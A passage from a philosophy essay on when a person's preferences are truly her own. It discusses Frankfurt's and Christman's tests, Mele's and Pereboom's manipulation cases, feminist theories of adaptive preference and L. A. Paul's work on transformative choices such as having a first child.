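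The theories that seemed to compete give much the same result. Helen is wholehearted, as Frankfurt requires, and her values support what she does, as Watson requires. She can reflect critically, so on Dworkin's account the only remaining question is whether life at the firm compromised her independence. Full information need not help either. She may know how lonely traders tend to become and still think the job is worth it. An adviser who began with her outlook as a teacher could know the same facts and tell her to leave. Sobel calls this the problem of "too many voices". As a person's outlook changes, so does the advice her informed self would give, and the account gives no way to tell which adviser to believe.

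Helen's preference would fail if it had to satisfy her old standard as well as her new one, but this requirement is open to Forrester's objection to judging new desires by old ones. It would also rule out the new preferences of a man who learned as a child to despise foreigners, works beside some for three years and comes to value their friendship. His new friendships are a disgrace by his old standard. He has gone through the same four steps as Helen, and most people would say he has improved.

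Helen could instead examine how her standard changed. If she judges the change by her present values, she may well conclude that the firm cured her of laziness. Watson discusses a more extreme case in his introduction to *Free Will*. He suggests that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might satisfy Frankfurt's test, and adds in a note that the point applies equally to his own view. Helen might lose confidence, though, if she discovered that she had come to admire achievement only because it relieved her guilt about her friends. She would then have learned how she came to value achievement, but nothing new about what she wants or values now.

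## Manipulation and the history of a preference

Nobody at the trading firm set out to change what Helen cared about, but in a well-known example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean deliberately has someone's values changed. Cyr's *Manipulation and Constitutive Luck* quotes the example at length. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares about many things more than philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. The brainwashers also erase all her competing values. Beth now loves working late, and on reflection she approves of loving it.

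The example supports an argument that history matters:

1. Ann's preference for long hours is her own.
2. Beth's present state of mind matches Ann's in every way that could make a preference one's own.
3. Beth's preference is not her own.
4. If only a person's present state of mind counted, Ann and Beth would have to get the same verdict.
5. So it also matters how a person came to have a preference.

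Beth's memories still differ from Ann's, and her new enthusiasm may puzzle her. But people can endorse a preference that puzzles them, so this difference seems too small to explain the verdict. Most critics reject the third premise instead. Philosophers call the conclusion historicism. Structuralism is the opposing view that only the present state of mind counts.

Mele usually asks about free action and moral responsibility, for example whether Beth deserves credit for staying late one evening to review a manuscript. This is not quite the same as asking whether her preference is her own. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that such cases trouble us because the victim has lost her autonomy, which he thinks responsibility does not require. If he is right, Beth could be responsible for what she does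 even though the preference behind it isn't her own.

### Christman's test

John Christman became a historicist partly because of a weakness in tests that ask whether a person's desires fit together. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that conditioning can produce a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that brainwashers could keep a whole life coherent in this way. He therefore looks at how each desire developed. In the formulation that Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes and discusses, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions:

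1. She did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Minimal rationality requires only that the person's beliefs not obviously contradict one another and that her desires not be circular. Christman told Mele in correspondence that the person must be minimally rational now as well as while the desire was developing.

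Beth fails the test because she would have fought the brainwashers if she had known what they were doing. Helen's case is harder. If she had noticed in her first year at the firm that she was starting to admire achievement because it eased her guilt about her friends, she might have resisted. By her third year, she probably would not have. When a person's values change slowly, her willingness to resist can change with them, and the test does not specify whether her earlier or later reaction counts.

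By 2009 Christman had restated the test in terms of alienation. The person imagines reflecting on a desire in light of how she acquired it, with nothing distorting her reflection. She is alienated from the desire if she feels and judges that it cannot be part of an acceptable story of her life, given her sense of who she has been over time. The desire passes this part of the test if she would not be alienated from it. Christman intends the full set of conditions to be generally sufficient for autonomy.

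The change makes it easier for people who resisted something they are now glad of to pass the test. It also makes Beth's case less clear. If she learns what the dean did, she may be furious with him and still find that philosophy fits well into her life story, because she now judges the story by the values he gave her. To exclude her preference, Christman has to say that the brainwashing still distorts her reflection. That is plausible, but the exclusion then depends mostly on the condition about distortion, and Christman needs a way to tell distortion from an ordinary change of outlook.

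### Bypassing a person's control

Mele's approach begins with the capacities people use to control their mental lives, such as the ability to critically assess, endorse and sustain their values. *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) uses "bypassing" for processes that change someone's attitudes without engaging these capacities. If the dean had argued with Beth until she agreed that philosophy deserved more of her time, he would have engaged her capacities, but the brainwashers bypassed them.

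Bypassing a person's reflection can't be enough to discredit a preference, because it happens constantly. A spike in blood sugar or a bad meal can affect a decision in this way. Mele describes a dieter, Carl, who has resolved not to snack for six months. He has a couple of moderate urges a day and gives in to one about every ten days. A prankster flashes a subliminal message that gives him one more moderate urge, and he eats a snack. The message is a covert influence in Colburn's sense, but Mele thinks Carl is plausibly as responsible as he would be for any other lapse.

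Theorists who rely on bypassing therefore add that the change must be significant. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a condition on which someone neither acts freely nor is responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

1. For years before the manipulation, his values ruled out his even wanting to do that kind of thing.
2. He was responsible for having those long-standing values.
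3. Shortly before he acted, manipulators suddenly gave him radically different values, which make the action attractive to him. He had not agreed to this and was not responsible for it.
4. As a result, either he can do otherwise only because of other implanted values, which are radically unlike the old ones, or he cannot do otherwise in the sense in which Martin Luther said he could do no other.

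Luther's reasoning was working properly. He "could not" act differently because he saw so clearly what he had to do.

The condition fits another of Mele's characters, Sally, better than it fits Beth. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists replace her values overnight with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, thinks it over, sees that the desire fits her new values, and kills him that afternoon. Sally's old values ruled out such a desire, whereas Beth's presumably allowed her to want to stay late occasionally, so it is doubtful that Beth meets the first requirement. Even if she does not, her preference may not be her own, because Mele does not claim that the condition describes the only way to lose freedom.

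### Upbringing, therapy and drugs

A two-year-old whose parents teach her to share cannot examine how her values are developing. We can apply Christman's test by imagining that she does, but she has hardly any values to judge by except those her parents are giving her. And if being two counts as a factor that inhibits reflection, nobody's first values pass the test. The bypassing test has the opposite problem, because parents can't bypass capacities that their child does not yet have. It therefore rules out little, even when parents teach cruelty.

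Mele tries to distinguish an ordinary upbringing from manipulation by comparing two small boys. Mickey is kind, and is about to do the first kind thing for which he is at all responsible. Mike was a rascal until last night, when manipulators gave him Mickey's values. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit for behaving kindly the next morning. Mickey, by contrast, had learned from the consequences of his actions and changed his behaviour accordingly, which gave him some control over his values, though not enough to make him responsible for them.

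A religious education can last for fifteen years and consist largely of reasons, stories and arguments, which engage a pupil's capacities. It also need not replace any earlier values, so Mele's four requirements do not apply. Whether it meets Christman's second condition depends on how the school treats doubt. A pupil who is allowed to question the doctrine and still keeps it can pass. If her teachers persuade her that doubting is a sin, they have given her a reason not to reflect, and her lack of resistance counts for little. Many schools fall in between, welcoming questions about everything except the existence of God, for example, and the test has no threshold for how much discouragement is too much.

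Psychotherapy can change a person's values as much as a religious education can, and if it works through the patient's own understanding, it engages her capacities for control. Christman adds that if some people need therapy before they can reflect on their motives, they need it to be autonomous. But his 1991 wording has an odd result when a patient spends months resisting a change that she later thinks saved her marriage. Her new desires fail the first condition because she resisted their development. They do better on the later version because she is not alienated from them now.

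A drug acts on the brain directly, whether or not the person wants to take it. Bypassing theorists usually make an exception for changes the person arranged or agreed to. De Marco compares an offender who freely consents to treatment with one the state treats against his will. Both might end up with the same new attitudes, but only the second has a complaint about how he got them. Christman likewise says that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way.

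Consent to taking a drug may not cover all its effects. De Marco imagines a drug that increases empathy and, as a side effect, gives people a taste for comedy films. A volunteer who expected only the empathy has not obviously agreed to the new taste. Liking comedies is harmless, but a drug could also make her indifferent to her job or her husband. The more a treatment changes what she cares about, the harder it is to say that she knew what she was agreeing to.

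### An agent with no past

Some philosophers imagine an agent who begins to exist with a complete set of beliefs, desires and values. Mele's example is Athena, who appears by magic. Because she can shed any value at will, Mele thinks she can have her values autonomously from the first moment, if she is possible. He is not sure that she is. On Donald Davidson's theory of the mind, she would not have any thoughts yet, because thoughts get their content partly from a history of dealing with the world.

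To avoid that objection, Mele imagines "minutelings". Technicians grow cloned human bodies that have never been conscious and load each one with a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. The resulting person lives for at most a minute. Mele does not know whether a minuteling would be responsible for a decision made in that minute, so he requires only that people lack a certain kind of past. Fischer and Mark Ravizza think a stronger requirement is needed, that an agent must already have taken responsibility for the way she makes decisions, on the basis of appropriate evidence about herself.

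An instant copy of Ann would therefore pass Mele's requirement, even though her maker chose all her values. Someone else supplied Beth's values too, but the brainwashers also took away a life she had thought about and endorsed. Historicists who accept the copy's values seem to object mainly to this loss.

### The view that only the present counts

Frankfurt accepts that Beth and Ann are alike. He holds that if a person wholeheartedly endorses a desire that fits well enough with the rest of their psychology, then as far as responsibility goes "it really does not matter how he got that way" (quoted in Mele).

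In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) defends the same conclusion without relying on Frankfurt's higher-order desires. He considers a version of the story in which the brainwashers make Beth a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If she then maliciously injures someone, the victim can correctly judge that Beth considered her own wishes a good enough reason to hurt them. Talbert thinks that blame is a response to this kind of ill will, and that the victim doesn't need to know where the ill will came from.

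This is a good argument about blame, but it does not settle when other people should defer to a preference. Suppose the original Beth, newly in love with philosophy, asks the dean to cancel her holidays. She may deserve credit for her hard work, but the dean may still have no right to treat her request as permission, because he secretly gave her the wish behind it.

Structuralists can find better evidence in ordinary life than in science fiction. Nomy Arpaly, whom Cyr quotes, describes committed partygoers who become committed workers and can attribute the change only to age or hormones. Other people begin to value parenthood the moment an unwanted child is born, or find or lose religion after a period of extreme loneliness. These changes are as uninvited as Beth's and involve as little reflection, yet few people would say that the new mother's love isn't hers.

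A historicist could reply that nobody manipulated the new mother. De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, distinguishes theories that emphasize the manipulator from theories that emphasize bypassing. A historicist who emphasizes the manipulator can easily exempt the mother's love, but has trouble with Natalie, an imaginary woman. An electromagnetic storm changes Natalie overnight exactly as the psychologists changed Sally, and she too kills her neighbour. If Sally is not responsible, it is hard to see why Natalie would be. A historicist who emphasizes bypassing can treat Sally and Natalie alike, but then has to explain why the mother's sudden change does not count against her love.

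Cyr argues that Beth is responsible after the brainwashing because ordinary people can also be responsible while acting from a character that is entirely a matter of luck. Anyone who is ever responsible for anything must have a first action for which they are responsible, and they cannot yet be responsible for the character behind it. Cyr answers the objection that adults have greater abilities than children by imagining two boys with identical minds, one of whom got his values from manipulators moments ago. He sees no basis for holding only the other boy responsible. Mele does, as his verdict on Mickey and Mike shows. They disagree about whether a small child's slight control over his values matters.

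In *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Cyr proposes a compromise in which a person's history can't remove responsibility by itself but can reduce it. Beth is therefore somewhat responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less than Ann is. Cyr extends this view to people changed by a transformative experience. Marcela Herdova had argued that such changes resemble manipulation because people cannot rationally choose them for the reasons that would justify them. Cyr largely agrees, and says that a cruel man made kind by a sudden conversion deserves some credit for his first good deed, but less than someone who had worked to become kind.

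The compromise suits preferences, since their authority can also come in degrees. It helps less when others have to make a decision. If a convert refuses blood because of his new faith, a surgeon must either operate or not, and she can't decide which just from knowing that the refusal is "somewhat his own".

### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue against compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. De Marco and Cyr describe his four cases, in each of which Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons:

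1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think, which makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill. He would not have done so otherwise.
2. Manipulators programmed Plum in advance to reason in this way.
3. Plum grew up in a selfish society that taught him to reason in this way.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing in a world where earlier causes determine every event, and he came to reason in this way.

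Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case. For example, he responds to reasons and approves of the desires he acts on. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible, so he is not responsible in the fourth either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determined his decision in every case.

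Some compatibilists look for a difference between the cases. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that in the first case Plum does not even exercise his own intentional agency, because the process that leads to his decision includes the neuroscientists' actions. Ordinary causes do not interfere in this way. But Buckareff answers only the first case, so Pereboom could begin with the second. Bypassing theories have trouble with that case if the programmers finished their work before Plum had any capacities to bypass.

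Michael McKenna argues in the opposite direction, starting from the ordinary Plum. He says an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that this Plum is responsible, so she should leave the question open. If the differences between the cases don't matter, she should leave it open in the first case too. This is a fair reply to someone who has not made up her mind, but to accept it she must give up a strong conviction about the button case in favor of a weaker one about ordinary life.

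Other critics doubt that manipulation is troubling because it determines what the victim does. In one example, a gentle woman named Paru is given a murderer's values overnight, but nothing determines what she does next. She might kill either of two neighbours or pass out, and she kills one of them. She seems no more responsible than Sally. If so, manipulation can undermine responsibility in a way that determination doesn't explain, although a sceptic can reply that no one is ever responsible.

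Each position has unwelcome implications. Historicists must accept that two people with matching minds can differ in whether their preferences are their own, and must explain how Beth differs from the convert and the new mother. Frankfurt must accept that the dean's plan leaves Beth as free in her work as Ann, and that Sally is as much to blame as Chuck. Anyone persuaded by Pereboom must accept that Ann deserves no more credit than Beth if determinism is true.

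Pereboom's conclusion is about responsibility, and extending it to the authority of preferences would bring back the overgeneralization problem. If earlier causes beyond a person's control were enough to deprive her preference of authority, then nobody would have to respect a patient's refusal of surgery if determinism were true. Someone who rejects blame still has to decide whose wishes to respect, and may have good reason to treat Ann's differently from Beth's.

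### Living with an implanted value

Mele continues Beth's story. The brainwashers did not change what she valued most, and a year later she embraces her devotion to philosophy as part of a package that supports it. Mele thinks she can now be responsible for acting on that devotion. In De Marco's adaptation, scientists give Paul, a selfish father, the values of a good father while he sleeps. Paul had always cared most about his own happiness. After a year he discovers that his children's welfare makes him happier than anything else, so he identifies with his new values.

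Such stories work because the person keeps an old value by which to judge the new one. De Marco describes an easier case in which manipulators give Judith a powerful desire to punch her friend Jane but leave all her other values intact. If she examines the desire and does not want to change it much, she can act on it freely. If she wants to be rid of it but has had no chance to weaken it or learn to resist it reliably, she does not act on it freely.

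The hard cases are those in which the manipulators also supplied the values the person uses to examine the change. Paul reflects on his new values on the first morning and embraces them, and that afternoon he takes out a large loan for his daughter's education. If one chance to reflect were enough to make him free, bypassing theorists could not explain why the loan was not a free decision. Fischer requires "a reasonable and fair opportunity" to filter a new attitude through one's character and reasoning, but Paul's character is part of what the scientists changed. De Marco wrote in 2021 that no bypassing theorist had fully solved this problem, and Mele does not address it in his 2025 paper.

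Cyr thinks his own view avoids the difficulty. On this view, Beth is slightly responsible from the start, and becomes more so as she reflects on her values, shapes them and endorses them, just as a child does. A child also begins with values that other people supplied, so it would be strange to demand more of Beth. But Cyr still has to explain why using some implanted values to review others gives Beth more control over them, when it seemed to give Paul so little.

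Part of the answer may be that, over a year, things happen that the manipulators did not plan. Time helps only if it gives the person real chances to change her mind. Suppose one Beth spends ten years alone at her desk, approving of her life every evening. Another Beth argues with her old friends, has a book rejected, takes a long holiday and hears about the brainwashing, and still wants to do philosophy. The second Beth has a much better claim that the preference is hers, although the first has approved of it just as often.

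Even the first Beth would have reason to object if a new dean offered to restore her old values by the same method. He would be erasing what she now cares about without her consent, as the first dean did. Others may therefore have to respect her preference before she has made it her own, and she can still claim compensation for how she got it.

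## Tests of a preference's content and social setting

Christman's historical test rules out Beth's love of long hours because she had other values and would have resisted the brainwashers. The test is harder to use to rule out the preferences of a woman whose family taught her from early childhood to put others first, because she may never have had a value that would make her resist. Some philosophers conclude that a test must also consider what a person prefers, how she regards herself, or how much control she has over her life.

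### The Deferential Wife

The standard example is the Deferential Wife in Thomas Hill's *Servility and self-respect*, first published in The Monist in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband likes, invites the guests he wants and has sex whenever he is in the mood. She moves to a new city for his job and thinks leaving her friends matters little by comparison. He doesn't defer to her on other things in return. She rarely forms interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

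If she has thought about all this and approves of it, her preferences are her own on Frankfurt's account. Unlike the wife in Friedman's example, who wanted to leave the dishes in the sink, she feels no reluctance. Christman's test may not help either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Paul Benson doubts that people with deeply ingrained norms would have resisted those norms even if they had watched them develop.

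Hill was puzzled that servility seems a vice even though nobody seems entitled to complain if a servile person sacrifices only her own interests. He answered that she fails to appreciate her equal rights. As he recalls in *Self-respect reconsidered*, he thought that such a person might be unaware of her equal status or might value it too little. Telling her about her rights might be enough only in the first case. Hill identifies a moral failing in both cases, but showing that she isn't governing her own life takes a further argument.

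### Limits on what a person may prefer

Natalie Stoljar offers such an argument in *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000). She draws on Kristin Luker's *Taking Chances* (1975), a study of women in California who knew how to use contraception but had sex without it and later sought abortions. Luker argued that they had not been irrational, because they had weighed, often tacitly, the drawbacks of contraception against the chance and consequences of pregnancy. Some drawbacks were social, since a woman who prepared for sex was admitting that she expected to have it, which respectable women were not supposed to do. Pregnancy also had possible attractions, such as proving that she was fertile or finding out whether her partner would marry her.

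Suppose a woman puts her chance of pregnancy without contraception at 5 per cent and the burden of a pregnancy at 100, so the expected burden is 5. If she puts the burden of using contraception at 8, mostly because of the stigma, she does better to take the risk. Without the stigma, that burden would be 2, and she would use contraception.

Luker's women can pass the procedural tests: they can reason soundly, be free of brainwashing and endorse their decisions. Stoljar thinks that feminists will still deny that these women decided autonomously, because they relied on an oppressive norm about how women should behave. She calls the view that preferences based on such norms are not autonomous the "feminist intuition", and concludes that autonomy requires more than passing the procedural tests.

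Her solution is a strong substantive theory, which directly limits the content of the preferences or values that a person can autonomously hold or act on. According to Lee (2022) in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, Stoljar explains this limit by arguing that people who have internalized oppressive norms lack normative competence, which requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection. Susan Wolf's character JoJo illustrates a related idea. The son of a sadistic tyrant, JoJo has grown up admiring his father's cruelty and endorses his own, but his upbringing has left him unable to tell right from wrong. Similarly, a woman who believes that decent women don't plan for sex will be reasoning from a false premise, however carefully she reflects.

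Critics object that strong substantive theories confuse governing oneself with governing oneself well, since people can gamble away their savings autonomously. Wolf can reply that she requires only the ability to recognize good reasons, and people with that ability can still choose badly. The reply is less convincing if competence also requires true beliefs about the relevant norms, because autonomous people could then be wrong about much less.

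Friedman objects to Frankfurt but does not want to limit what people may prefer. She thinks a woman who stays with a violent husband because of her religious views about marriage can be acting autonomously, provided those views are what she really cares about. The woman may know that staying threatens her future autonomy and still rank other things above it. Friedman considers her less autonomous than a woman who rejects such norms altogether, but still autonomous enough to qualify.

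### A sense of one's own worth

Benson instead requires that a person trust herself to run her own life. He imagines an excitable, imaginative woman prone to emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a doctor whom she trusts, tells her that she is mentally unstable, and the medical establishment agrees. She comes to believe that she is going mad. Her reasoning is unimpaired and she has accepted the opinion of apparent experts, but she has lost that trust in herself.

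On Benson's view, a person acts autonomously only if she regards herself as competent to answer for what she does. She must feel able to answer the demands that she thinks others might appropriately make of her. This is a weak substantive theory because it requires a sense of worth without ruling out any particular preference.

Benson's test explains what has gone wrong for the doctor's wife. The Deferential Wife also fails it if she doubts that she is fit to decide anything. But she may be proud of how well she serves her husband and happy to explain herself to anyone, in which case she passes. Stoljar makes this objection using Benson's own example of a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks because she thinks her worth depends on them. The student accepts the fashion industry's standards, so she can feel fully competent to answer to them.

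Andrea Westlund proposes that an autonomous person must be disposed to answer for herself when critics challenge her commitments. The Deferential Wife would probably fail this test, because she would give her husband's reasons rather than her own. Another woman might defend the same way of life in her own words and listen seriously to objections. Westlund accepts that this woman is autonomous, whereas Stoljar would point out that she still prefers subservience.

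### Control over one's life

Marina Oshana thinks these theories focus too much on people's psychology. She says the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient." For Oshana, autonomy requires actual power and authority over the choices that shape one's life. One of her examples is a woman under the Taliban who cannot support herself, travel without a male relative's permission or decide how long her daughters stay at school. Even if she sincerely approves of these rules, she doesn't control her life.

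The woman's preferences do not affect this verdict. On Oshana's account, a newly released prisoner who would rather return to jail can be autonomous if he also has the necessary mental abilities, because nobody now directs his life. Joseph Raz supports the related requirement of adequate options with the example of a woman hunted by a wild animal on a desert island. She may reason well, but she has to spend all her time trying not to be eaten.

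Oshana's test applies to a whole life, so it does little to establish the authority of a single preference. A political prisoner has almost no control over her daily life, but her wish to go free is clearly her own, and others have good reason to respect it. Christman objects that the test builds in an egalitarian political ideal, since it seems to deny autonomy to anyone who willingly accepts a subordinate place.

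### Injustice as a cause

Enoch agrees with Stoljar that a wholehearted preference may not be a person's own, but he rejects tests of content. He considers a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She grew up in a society that expects this of women and routinely violates their rights. Another woman might make the same sacrifice purely from love, in a place where nobody expects it. The two preferences have the same content, so a test of content cannot distinguish them, but Enoch thinks only the first lacks autonomy.

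He proposes that a preference is not fully autonomous if injustice towards the person who has it played the right sort of causal role in shaping it. This historical test relies on a moral judgment about how others treated her, not about what she prefers. Even an admirable preference can therefore fail the test if somebody produced it by unjust means. The fox's preference passes because nobody wronged him. If someone had taken grapes that belonged to the fox and put them out of reach, his new indifference to them would not be fully autonomous.

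Injustice can also have harmless effects on what people want. Suppose kidnappers hold someone for years in a room with a piano, and he comes to love playing it. Enoch thinks this preference is the captive's own because the injustice of the confinement is incidental to it, though he admits he cannot say exactly which causal routes from injustice to preference matter. He also thinks a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it shaped the preference.

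Pettigrew offers the counterexample of a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He cannot overcome the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he reluctantly joins an activist group. In time he comes to value working with others so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. It would be strange to call this preference nonautonomous, even though oppression produced it.

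Enoch has a possible answer. He thinks people can make such a preference their own if they understand where it came from and endorse it anyway. The activist seems to have done so. But the Deferential Wife might say that she has too, so Enoch must require that injustice has not also shaped the endorsement. That may be very hard to establish for someone whose whole outlook comes from an unjust upbringing.

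Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's test is circular. A society might give women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and its members might grow up wanting the roles they get. Whether that society is unjust may depend partly on whether these satisfied preferences are really theirs, but on Enoch's test, whether the preferences are really theirs depends on whether the society is unjust. The objection works only where nothing else settles whether the society is unjust. For example, a society that lets women starve violates their rights whatever they have come to want.

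In his essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of social penalties and a partner's insistence. Looking after the child forces Holt to pay attention to it, and games that once seemed dull come to seem like a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew thinks Holt can later give fully effective consent to a second child because Holt's partner and society, though they acted unjustly, left Holt room to form a view of parenthood independently. Someone who adopted self-denying preferences because her family punished every selfish wish had much less room.

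### Bargaining with patriarchy

Critics worry that substantive tests give outsiders a reason to ignore the women they claim to help. Narayan (2002), in *Minds of Their Own*, describes two caricatures that lead to this mistake. The "prisoner of patriarchy" obeys patriarchal rules only because others force her to, while the "dupe of patriarchy" obeys because she completely accepts the rules.

Narayan compares both with Pirzadi women, members of a Sufi community in India who live in partial seclusion and veil in public. They complain that the veil makes them faint in hot weather and trip into drains, and joke that it makes them look like water buffaloes. They know that seclusion has limited their education and call themselves "frogs in a well". But veiling is also part of who they are and gives them standing in the community. Some also use the veil to slip off to the cinema when their husbands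 think they are at the bazaar.

Narayan describes such women as bargaining with patriarchy, a phrase Kandiyoti had used earlier in *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988). They choose a bundle of things, some of which they don't want, because they lack the power to take it apart. Narayan therefore proposes a very thin test for decisions about state coercion. A choice is autonomous if the person is a normal adult without serious cognitive or emotional impairments and nobody literally coerces her. To show that forcing women to unveil would not free them, she asks readers to imagine police chasing women who wear makeup and making them scrub their faces.

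Enoch can accept much of this. A woman who would drop the veil if she could keep her standing has not adapted her preferences, and he thinks taking away her best available option would harm her further. She consented to veiling rather than losing her standing, but not to having only those two options, so her choice doesn't justify the limits placed on her.

Narayan and Enoch disagree about women whose preferences really have changed because of injustice. Narayan would still protect their choices from state coercion. Enoch thinks that in their case one important reason for leaving them alone, respect for the values they live by, is weaker or absent. He adds that this is never in itself a reason to interfere, and that interference may still have bad effects or deny women the final say over their lives. He also denies that it insults these women to say injustice changed their preferences, since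 the fault lies in how others have treated them.

That answers the charge of blaming the victim, but Narayan's main concern is what governments will do with the diagnosis. Officials can't easily tell an adapted preference from a shrewd bargain, and Enoch concedes that finding out might require unacceptable intrusion. This is a good reason to use a thin test when deciding whether the state may coerce someone, as Narayan does, even if a more demanding test better describes what that person has lost through oppression.

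Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the rival theories describe different dimensions of autonomy: having real opportunities, having the skills to run one's life, and regarding oneself as entitled to do so. A Pirzadi woman might have the skills and regard herself as entitled to run her life, but have few opportunities. The endorsement test in the table below is Frankfurt's.

| Case | Endorsement | History | Content, self-regard or setting |
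|---|---|---|---|
| The runner who has "gone off" running | Passes: she is content with her new taste | Fails Elster's test, because frustration changed her taste without her intending it; passes Christman's, because she doesn't mind the cause | Passes: swimming isn't demeaning, and she runs her own life |
| Beth | Passes: she approves of loving philosophy | Fails: she would have resisted the brainwashers, and the dean wronged her | Passes Stoljar's and Benson's tests: her preference isn't servile, and she trusts her own judgment |
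| The Deferential Wife | Passes: she approves of serving her husband | Passes Christman's test if she would never have resisted; fails Enoch's if an unjust upbringing shaped her | Fails Stoljar's and Oshana's tests, because she prefers subservience and lives under it; may pass Benson's if she feels able to answer for herself |
| A Pirzadi woman who veils to keep her standing | Passes if she accepts the whole bargain on reflection | Passes Christman's test if she can accept how she came to make the bargain | Fails Oshana's test if men control her movements; passes Benson's if she feels able to answer for herself |

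## Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

Tests of endorsement, history and content apply to preferences that people already have. The preferences of a woman deciding whether to have her first child might pass all three, because she has thought about what she wants, nobody has manipulated her and she runs her own life. She still needs to know how good or bad being a parent would be for her. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that she can't find this out by imagining what it would be like, which is how most people try to do it.

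### Mary, Vegemite and the durian

Paul starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned everything science can teach about light, eyes and brains, but when she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson was arguing against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Paul takes no side in that dispute and borrows only the idea that some knowledge comes from experience alone. David Lewis, who defended physicalism, agreed with Jackson on this point. He had never tasted Vegemite, the Australian spread, and thought he could not learn what it tasted like from any description.

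Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that Mary could not sensibly decide to leave the room for the sake of seeing colour. Mary doesn't know how red will look to her, so she doesn't know whether it will delight or terrify her. Even if someone told her that she would feel joy, she wouldn't know what joy at seeing red is like or how intense it would be. She therefore has no basis for judging how much the experience would be worth to her.

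Ordinary people who have never tasted durian, a pungent fruit from Southeast Asia, are in Mary's position. Paul quotes a description comparing it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer, but this doesn't tell them whether they would like it. Paul calls eating durian for the first time "epistemically transformative" because a person can learn what it is like only by doing it, but the experience leaves her otherwise much the same. A "personally transformative" experience changes a person's core preferences or what it is like to be her. Becoming a vampire, the opening example in Paul's book, would be transformative in both ways, and Paul thinks becoming a parent usually is too.

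### The argument from ignorance

For the first child, Paul's argument runs:

1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to give at least approximate values to the outcomes of her options.
2. When people decide in the usual way whether to have a first child, these values depend largely on what each outcome would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own before she has one.
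4. So she cannot rationally give a value to having a child.
5. So she cannot choose rationally in the usual way.

The conclusion applies equally to people who stay childless because they think they would hate being parents. They may be right, but Paul would call that luck. She also accepts that if a woman who cannot have children is deeply sad because she expected motherhood to make her happy, her sadness is not rational, although Paul adds that it need not be wrong or unreasonable from the woman's point of view.

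Paul criticizes a way of choosing, not decision theory. In *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, Paul (2012) says decision theory can handle the problem if people choose on a different basis. For instance, a farmer who needs more hands for the harvest can rationally have children for that reason. But a modern couple can't easily escape the argument by adding such a reason to the usual ones. If passing on their genes is worth 3 to them, but the experience of parenthood might be worth anything from minus 50 to 50, knowing about the 3 hardly helps them decide.

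Critics have questioned the first two premises. Daniel Villiger (2024), in a review article also called *Transformative Experience*, explains that Paul treats utilities as real states of mind that people consult when they deliberate. Many economists instead treat utilities as a summary of a person's preferences, and call her rational if those preferences are consistent. On this view, a woman who simply prefers to have a child can be rational without consulting any utilities. This is a fair point about standard decision theory, but it is little help to a woman who is still working out which option to prefer.

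Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, criticize Paul's understanding of rational choice. They think that what an experience feels like is decisive only for a "texture fetishist", someone who cares about little else. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, answers that she does not set other values aside. She says that these values don't settle many hard personal choices, and that people facing such choices reasonably want to know what kind of life they would be giving up and what kind they would be getting.

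Decision theorists also have rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. A cautious person can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and a bold one can pick the option whose best outcome is best. Paul objects that both rules still require assigning values to the outcomes. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can compare a decent steak with chewy seafood because she has eaten steak and seafood before. But if she has never tasted anything like Vegemite, labeling the possible outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting" doesn't help, because she doesn't know how intense either would be.

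This answer works better against the bold rule than against the cautious one. The diner can't follow the bold rule without knowing whether delicious Vegemite would beat marmalade, but to follow the cautious rule she needs to know only that disgusting Vegemite would be worse, which she can know without tasting it. But following the cautious rule would mean never trying anything that might be disgusting, so few people would want to live by it.

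### A reply with numbers

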